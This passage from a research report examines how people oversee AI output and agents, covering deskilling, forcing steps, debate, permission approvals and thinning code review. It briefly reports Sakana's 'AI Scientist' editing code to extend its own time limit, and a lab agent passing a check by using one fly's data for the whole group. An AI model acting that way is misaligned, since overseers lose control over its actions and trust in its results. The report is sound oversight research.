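Other experiments found effects within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people solved arithmetic or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. They had probably become less willing to make an effort, since people are very unlikely to forget arithmetic that quickly. This is another reason to suspect that attention explains part of the Polish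 result.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants who asked an AI for help did worse after it was gone. But people who are bad at puzzles may ask for more help, so the AI may not be the cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance while they had it but had no detectable effect afterwards.

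Surveys cannot establish whether reviewers are losing their own skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and interpreted declines in confidence as a loss of skill. But confidence is a poor substitute for a test, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were often confident in code that was wrong.

A widely cited study of essay writing (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It used electroencephalography (EEG) to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays, and found the least engagement in those who used ChatGPT. One would expect this if the AI was doing part of the work. People's brains are also less active in some respects when they add with a calculator, but that doesn't show that they have forgotten how to add. To show a loss of skill, the researchers would have to compare how well people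 write without AI before and after a period of using it. Brain activity during essay writing is also weak evidence of whether a professional can still judge a ruling or a scan.

### Designing an unaided test at work

An office should start testing before it introduces the AI, because it cannot measure a baseline afterwards. In a benefits office, each referee could decide a set of old appeals from the file and the recording, without a draft to work from. Experienced referees would agree on the right answers beforehand, including which documents matter and which section of the statute applies. Two baseline tests a few weeks apart are better than one, since an unusually good result on a single test would make a later normal score look like a loss of skill.

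If the tool is already in use, the office can still mix rulings written before it arrived with recent ones that referees wrote without it, remove the dates, and have someone grade them all. The office should not compare work done with the AI to an exam taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it, but could not attribute the gap to AI because the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

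The office also needs a comparison group. A state that introduces the tool in stages can choose at random which offices get it first and test referees in all of them. Suppose the share of correct decisions falls from 80 to 74 percent in offices with the tool, and from 80 to 77 percent in those still waiting for it. Something else, such as a new law or a heavier caseload, probably lowered both groups' scores by three points, so the best estimate of the tool's effect is a fall of three points, not six. The comparison group also corrects for improvement from taking the test repeatedly.

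The office should then repeat the test, for example after three months, six months and every year, with new cases of similar difficulty each time. It should test people while they still use the tool on other days, as in Poland. Testing over several consecutive days can help distinguish a lapse of attention from a lost skill. If a referee misses documents on the first morning but is back at her baseline by the third day, she was probably out of the habit of looking for them. If she still applies the wrong section of the statute after a week, she has more likely forgotten the law.

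Someone has to check that the AI is off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway. In the second, about 25 percent used it despite an explicit warning. This stopped only after the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens. Referees whose jobs might depend on their scores would have an even stronger motive to cheat, so the office should promise not to use the results against individuals.

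### How many cases the test needs

Small losses take a great many cases to detect. Let *p*₁ be the share of successes before the AI arrives and *p*₂ the share afterwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cases needed in each period is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Starting from the Polish clinics' 28.4 percent, this gives:

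| Fall to detect | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 280 |
| 6 points | About 820 |
| 3 points | About 3,400 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. The Polish study, which compared 795 examinations with 648, was slightly too small to reliably detect even a fall as large as the one it found. The Norwegian study had just over 1,000 examinations by experienced doctors in each phase, enough to detect a fall of about five points but not three.

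With a comparison group, the office has to estimate the difference between two changes, each with its own random error, so it needs about twice as many cases in each group and period. To detect a fall of three points, it needs roughly 7,000 cases in each group and period, or 28,000 in total.

Eight referees who each decided ten cases a day would need more than eight weeks without the tool to get through 3,400 cases. The formula also treats cases as independent, but if one referee's skill collapses, the loss affects hundreds of her cases at once. More cases from the same eight referees would not show how other referees would change, so it is better to test more people.

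The office needs far fewer cases if it grades each one in detail instead of recording only whether the decision was right. Shen and Tamkin detected an effect with 52 people because each person received a score out of 27 and the effect was large (0.74 standard deviations). Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 63 people in each group. Comparing each referee with her own baseline reduces that number if individual scores are fairly stable. An office with eight referees will still detect only a drastic loss, so several offices would have to pool their results to detect a moderate one.

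### Whether lost skill means worse review

Most of these studies measured how well people do the task themselves, not how well they check an AI that does it. People can get worse at the task and still be good at checking. A doctor who no longer searches the bowel thoroughly may still see at once that the AI has marked a harmless fold. But she is less likely to notice a growth that the AI has left unmarked, because she has to search for it herself. If the same is true of referees, losing skill would most harm their ability to spot omissions, such as the payslip that a draft leaves out.

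There is some indirect evidence that reviewers' skill affects how many defects they catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the advanced programmers resolved over three times as many of the AI's silent defects as the beginners did. That result compares different people, so it does not show that a programmer who loses some of her skill will catch fewer defects. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions to cover the skills that oversight requires, but they did not ask participants to review the AI's work afterwards.

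*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* comes closest to the question, with a protocol for testing whether people who verify things with AI get better or worse at verifying them alone. It cites a study by Rani and colleagues (2026) that followed people over several weeks. Participants' accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined, but the study had no comparison group without AI.

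An office could test whether skill loss weakens oversight by having its referees, in each round, decide old appeals without a draft and review AI drafts with seeded errors. If the referees whose unaided scores fall the most also catch fewer errors, the loss of skill is probably weakening oversight. If their catch rates hold steady, they can still supervise the tool, and the main problem is that they could not replace it during an outage. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

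## Choosing what the reviewer sees and when

If reviewers miss too many errors, their office can retrain them or change the screen they work from. The screen's designer decides when reviewers see the AI's answer, what appears beside it, and how much effort approval takes. Researchers have tested all of these choices, and several designs that seemed sure to help did not.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

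Most tools show the AI's answer first. This saves the most time but exposes the reviewer to anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgments towards it. Suppose the AI concludes in a draft that a worker's repeated lateness was misconduct. A referee who reads the draft before the file will tend to look for late arrivals, and may skim past a note from the supervisor allowing him to start at ten. She might have noticed the note if she had read the file first.

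Cognitive forcing is a step that makes people think for themselves, such as recording an answer before seeing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine. Careful thought takes effort, so people make most decisions by mental shortcuts, and accepting an AI's answer is an efficient shortcut if the AI is usually right. Adding an explanation may not stop them from doing this, since people can treat its mere presence as a sign of competence. But a reviewer who has already committed to a different answer has a disagreement to resolve.

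Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this to AI advice. They showed 199 people on a crowdsourcing site photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to get the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove:

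| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing steps prevented a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions, without lowering overall accuracy. They worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than just waiting. The AI's mistakes were also fairly easy to check, because the ingredient it had missed was visible in the photograph.

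The AI can also act as a second reader after the reviewer has decided. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a clinic in Nairobi where medical workers used an AI to check their work. In a benefits office, the referee would write her ruling and the tool would then point out any exhibit she had not mentioned. She would stay in practice because she would do the whole job herself, but the office would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

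An AI that offers its correction only after the reviewer has made a choice can still mislead her. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose exercises for fictitious clients. Some chose first and then read why the AI preferred something else. When the AI was wrong, their final answers matched its suggestion 59 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that the criticism was persuasive because it addressed the person's own choice.

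### Trials with doctors

Flawed advice also misleads doctors, who have expertise that online participants lack. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for the group that received error-free advice.

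Both averages cover all six cases. If the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases it concerned, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, at roughly 23 percentage points. The trial shows that training people to criticise AI output is not enough to protect them from flawed advice. It had no group working without AI, so we cannot tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined whether doctors notice when an AI is breaking down. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90 percent for the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. In the last ten,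 the picture of the sound on the screen did not match the audio, a further clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and recorded a verdict, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52.1 percent, about the same as random guessing, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.6 percent. Individual scores varied widely enough that this gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

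As the AI got worse, participants lost accuracy when they revised their verdicts after seeing its answer. The verdicts they had recorded beforehand did not become significantly less accurate, but their confidence in those verdicts fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

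Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, and almost half of the sample had no professional experience. The results held after the researchers adjusted for experience, but the sample included only 11 experienced physicians. The AI also declined unusually fast and always in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the later scores.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure of cognitive forcing with an expert task. In a study of 373 people, three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

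Forcing may have worked with meals because participants could settle a disagreement by looking at the photograph again. Someone who hears a faint murmur and reads that the AI detected none has no easy way to tell which is right, so she may defer to the AI. Both kinds of disagreement occur in a benefits office. A referee who noted a payslip that the draft omits can check the file. But if she thinks the lateness was excusable and the draft treats it as misconduct, judging first gives her less protection.

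First verdicts are useful to the office even if they don't help the reviewers who record them. Suppose reviewers' first verdicts on yes-or-no questions are right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, they will disagree with it in 30 percent of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60 percent, disagreement rises to 45 percent. A manager who tracks this figure could spot a malfunction that each reviewer attributes to her own poor judgment. Schlicker and colleagues similarly want hospitals and developers to monitor systems across many cases. An office could do this by collecting first verdicts on a random sample of cases, which would take far less time than requiring them for all.

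### Explanations, evidence and confidence figures

An explanation could help a reviewer who knows less than the AI by breaking its answer into steps, some of which she can check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, "Exhibit 4, page 2, records three absences" tells the reviewer where to look, whereas "The evidence as a whole shows misconduct" leaves her with as much work as before.

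Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared nine forms of help at Google DeepMind. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a judgment with a confidence figure. The researchers showed each group of raters different parts of this output. They concentrated on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, where its judgment was right only 60.5 percent of the time. Compared with raters who worked alone, the main forms of help had these effects:

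| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear effect |
| The AI's judgment only | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Judgment and confidence figure | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgment | More accurate | Less accurate |
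| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Raters who saw them were right 79.3 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 percent. A quotation can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can reach a different one.

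Legal review gives similar results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites passages for reviewers checking whether a filing meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant does not respond. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points from about 88 percent. Reviewers made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance on a charged-off debt and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address. Reviewers can confirm these facts on the page, so the result may not carry over to judgments about whether conduct was reasonable.

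The benefit of a design can also disappear as reviewers improve. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its judgment and confidence made raters less accurate. An office that tests a display on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience. It should also count the errors reviewers catch instead of asking them whether the display is clear. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

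A confidence figure is meant to help the reviewer see which answers need a closer look. For this to work, answers marked 60 percent have to be right about 60 percent of the time. The fact-checker's figures came fairly close, yet adding them to its judgment still led raters to accept wrong answers. In the 2021 meal experiment, showing a confidence figure when the AI was unsure also had no clear benefit. A referee who sees "65 percent" may take it as a reason to agree, though it means about one in three such drafts is wrong.

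Confidence can be more useful for choosing which cases people review. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's confident judgments and used the majority verdict of unaided raters for the 280 uncertain sentences. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when the raters had quotations to help them. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure on other oversight questions, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. These results make it unwise to copy another office's cut-off.

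### Alternatives, critiques and debate

A reviewer who knows less than the AI may not think of other possible answers, so a tool could list some. This helps only if the right answer is on the list and she recognises it. In the exercise study, naming an alternative beside the AI's suggestion did not make people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But whenever the suggestion was wrong, the system offered an even worse alternative, so the study was a poor test of whether a good one would help. Reviewers can also miss a good alternative, as they often did when Shi and colleagues tested ranked answers.

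An AI-written critique can help a reviewer if it cites a page she can check, because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. But the AI can also waste her time with false objections, and she may assume the draft is sound if the AI raises no objections.

There is less human evidence for critiques than for quotations. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier study of CriticGPT, an AI that points out faults in other AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that the study found a trade-off between being comprehensive and avoiding invented faults. An office that tries a critic should therefore count both the additional errors reviewers catch and the sound drafts they send back.

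In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might recognise it once the opposing AI points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. Participants chose between the claims before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another group had a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two claims, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

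The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. Two other groups also read debates. One rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, though afterwards it answered a related question instead of the one debated, and the other rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant. The three results suggest that reading a debate raises a layperson's accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, but this estimate is quite uncertain.

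Other studies disagree about how much debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate improved people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 more than a single adviser did. The benefit was largest for people who already held mainstream beliefs, who presumably needed the least correction. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, the opposing arguments neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored them, and quotations worked significantly better. In that debate, each side had only one turn, so neither could answer the other.

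Debate also suits cases that are in real doubt better than cases where the AI is usually right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, neither claim was more likely to be true at the outset. A benefits tool, however, might be right 95 percent of the time, and debating every draft would then give a mistaken objection an equal hearing in nearly every case. If the judge had the final say and was right in 60 percent of debates, the office would make far fewer errors by accepting every draft unread. It makes more sense to debate only the drafts that a reviewer already doubts, and to have both sides cite pages in the file.

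If several people judge a debate, they should each give a verdict before discussing it. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident judges, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When people instead discussed the debate with each other, they gained nothing beyond what they had gained from reading it.

### Warnings, delays and required reasons

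The designer can also add friction by making approval slower or more effortful. Warnings add the least friction. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the fact-checker's evidence could mislead them and that its rating could be wrong, but the raters still over-relied on it. A warning that appears on every draft gives the reviewer no reason to doubt one draft more than another.

Delays have slightly better support. In the meal experiment, making people wait 30 seconds seemed to work about as well as making them answer first. The waiting participants could see the photograph and form their own view. A referee looking at a blank screen can't do that, so an office that uses a delay should show her the file during it.

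Requiring a reason could make the reviewer look for support before she approves, but the 2021 experiment did not test this. The wording of the question probably matters. She can answer "Why do you agree?" by pasting "I agree with the draft" into every case, while "Which exhibit most weakens this ruling?" is harder to answer without opening the file. The office should ask for a reason whether she approves or rejects, because a form that appears only after a rejection makes approving less work than rejecting.

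The added time is the easiest drawback to estimate. Suppose that judging first takes ten extra minutes per case and raises the catch rate from 50 to 60 percent. In 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, reviewers would spend 167 extra hours to catch five more errors, or about 33 hours for each. If the office could identify 200 drafts that contained 30 of the errors and had reviewers judge first only on those, they would spend 33 extra hours to catch three more, or about 11 hours for each. But they would give no extra scrutiny to the 20 errors in the other 800 drafts. Whether 11 hours is too much depends on how badly a wrong ruling harms the claimant.

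The irritation that a forcing step causes is harder to weigh. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated interfaces with such a step as more complex, and that those who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses the design its reviewers prefer may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. But reviewers also have a motive to get around a step they dislike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

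Forcing also works better for some people than for others. In the meal experiment, people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from it, and in the psychiatric study the failure was most marked among those who enjoy such work less. The step can therefore improve the average result while hardly helping some reviewers.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure habituation, the fading of a response through repetition. The meal study, for example, took 15 minutes on average. A step that surprises a reviewer at first may become a reflex after many cases, as happens to users of AI agents who keep seeing permission requests. An office can check for this by measuring the catch rate when it introduces the step and again some months later. If reviewers' written reasons have become shorter and more alike over that time, that is another warning sign.

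### Designs meant to teach the reviewer

Almost all of these experiments measured how well people decided while the AI was available. The study of exercise advice also measured how well people did afterwards without it. Its 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, depending on their group, and then five more alone.

The study tested contrastive explanations, which show why the AI's choice is better than the one the person would probably have made, rather than just listing the reasons for it. The researchers predicted the person's choice with a model trained on laypeople's answers. If most people would recommend resistance training for a client, for example, the explanation might be that pilates does more for her flexibility. A benefits tool could similarly explain why a case that looks like misconduct is not.

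With scores adjusted for initial performance, people who had received contrastive explanations answered 47 percent of the final questions correctly, compared with 39 percent for those who had received ordinary explanations and 32 percent for those who had practised without AI. Making people choose before seeing a contrastive explanation had no clear advantage for learning in this study. They scored 43 percent, which was not significantly different from the score of either group shown explanations immediately, and they felt less competent and less free in their choices.

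People learned something from the explanations even though the AI was wrong in four of the 14 practice questions, but the explanations did not make them better at catching those errors. When the AI was wrong, participants with its help chose the best exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those without it. An office that adopts such explanations to build skill would still need another safeguard against wrong drafts.

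The final questions came in the same session, so nobody knows whether the gain would last. Participants were also beginners, and an experienced referee has less to learn from an explanation aimed at common mistakes. There is even less evidence for the other designs. The meal experiment, the trials of flawed advice and failing heart-sound AI, and the debate studies did not test whether people became better or worse at the task without AI. Requiring an independent verdict did not improve accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues think it may still help preserve diagnostic skill, but they did not measure this. Reviewers' own impressions won't settle the question, because in the exercise study people's sense of competence was unrelated to how much they had learned.

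## Reviewing agents that produce more than a person can read

Forced first answers and quoted evidence suit a reviewer who has a single answer to judge. An AI agent takes many steps to complete a task, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose a benefits office replaced its drafting tool with an agent that also requests payroll records, searches call logs and assembles the case file. At present, a referee can find an overlooked payslip by comparing the draft with the file. If the agent never requested the payslip, the file wouldn't contain it either, and she might need the record of the agent's steps to discover the omission.

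The record of an agent's work is often too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Most users rely on the agent's own summary instead of reading everything it produced. If the agent misread a file, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. Passi and Singh warn that asking the agent to explain its actions afterwards is a poor substitute for a usable record.

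The reviewer of an agent's work is often also the agent's user. She knows what she wanted, but every fault she finds delays her own work.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh compare three ways to oversee an agent. A person can audit its work afterwards, monitor it live, or steer it by setting instructions and limits before it starts.

| Practice | What the person must know | Time it takes | How it fails |
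|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | What a sound method looks like, and where the record shows the method used | Grows with the length of the record | A correct result hides a bad method, or the harm is already done |
| Monitoring | Which signs show that the work is going wrong | Lasts as long as the agent runs | Events move too fast, or the fault leaves the signs unchanged |
| Steering | Which mistakes the agent is likely to make | Comes before the task, though settings can be reused | Vague instructions leave the agent to guess, and detailed ones take too much work |

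Their examples come from a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One task compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only when it audited the agent's steps.

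Monitoring is easier if the person knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The laboratory did not watch its agents continuously, but its lead researcher showed how a simple graph could reveal errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the graph should move in opposite directions. Anyone who knows this can check it in seconds. But the check would miss another likely fault. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

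A scientist steering an agent has to decide how much to specify. The laboratory compared short prompts, which gave the agent little more than the goal and the data, with long ones that spelled out intermediate steps. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a short prompt, but a long one cost more to run. A scientist who has to write out the whole method also saves less time by delegating.

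Instructions alone may not restrain an agent. When experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit is safer if the agent has no permission to change it. Restricting permissions also saves the reviewer effort, because she sets the restrictions once and doesn't have to watch for the actions they block.

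Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. This would shorten audits, but they did not test whether it helps people find more errors. The redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* hardly improved accuracy.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents for work every day.

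The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed actions it must not take, drafted plans with it, and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later, and make a different one.

Developers rarely watched agents work, probably because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. When they noticed an agent going wrong, their corrections often failed. One developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

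They talked most about reviewing the finished code. They found it hard to understand code they had not written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. Asking the agent to fix a fault gave them more to read, because it might also have changed other parts of the code.

Some developers still checked everything. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," said one who had to answer questions about the code in meetings. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also found four shortcuts:

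- **Treating the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent did.** One developer reviewed the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- **Taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct.** Another developer thought people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over the agent's explanations, its list of changes or the names of new functions for anything odd.
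- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

Each shortcut misses a different kind of fault. An agent can depart from a sound plan, so a reviewer who approves the plan still doesn't know whether the agent followed it. Tests cover only what their author thought of, so they missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Skimming finds things that look strange, but the fruit fly results looked normal. The developer who used Go did read the code, but may not have known enough to recognise a fault.

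One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though both may have misunderstood the same ambiguous request.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. This explanation is reasonable, but we cannot tell from the interviews which shortcuts are safe, because the researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The sample was small and came mostly from one company. Agents now also take on longer tasks than most of these developers assigned in 2025.

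Programmers have an advantage over many other reviewers because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, ordinary software can check much of an agent's code and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. A benefits office has no tests to run on a ruling, so its referees would have to rely more on plans, summaries and skimming.

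### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone does not show approval fatigue, because most requests are harmless. If 3 percent of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent.

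An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

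The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because none of their own code was at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing "auto mode", in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. A fair comparison would also need the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked, which these figures don't include.

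Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

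Users treat plans very differently from permission requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. One explanation is that plans are less frequent and concern choices users care about. But users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch errors. An office could test whether people review plans more carefully than permission requests by planting errors in both.

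### What AI companies report about their own work

The companies that build these agents also use them to develop new AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic reported that by August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects Claude's course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

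OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output. Even if researchers did nothing but review, they would have less than 20 minutes for each hour of agent time.

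Over six months, OpenAI's researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues caution that interventions are weak evidence of understanding. A researcher who sees an experiment crash can tell the agent to try again without knowing why it crashed.

Some employees at AI companies say they now read little of the code their models write. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and warned that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had to ask another copy of the model to read its output. An Anthropic employee said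 that on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These individual accounts do not show how common the experience is.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it already has. If review is the bottleneck, people are still reviewing. A company can remove the bottleneck by slowing the agents, automating the checks or letting people read less. Selsam's and roon's accounts suggest that some researchers are reading less.

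### Fewer review comments per line of code

Open-source projects publish their code and the discussion around it, so outsiders can count how often people comment on a change. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories at 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written changes, with late 2025 and the first half of 2026.

By the second quarter of 2026, human reviewers were leaving 64 percent fewer comments per 1,000 lines on AI-written changes than they had left on changes in early 2024. On changes with no detected AI use, they were leaving 54 percent fewer. The researchers could detect AI-written code only when it left a trace, so some of those changes probably contained it too.

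Someone tracking only the share of changes that received a review would have missed this decline. That share stayed at about 80 percent for changes without detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The share clearly fell only for accounts that submitted very many changes, from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, though it fell less among repositories that stayed active throughout.

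Comments per line may have fallen without reviewers becoming lazier. The amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183 percent, so the rate would have fallen to about a third even if reviewers had left as many comments as before. The code may also have needed fewer comments, or people may have raised their questions with the agent before submitting it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat the decline as a sign of reduced attention, but not as proof that reviewers understand less. They propose to test understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible explain the work without AI help.

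### How many outputs to sample

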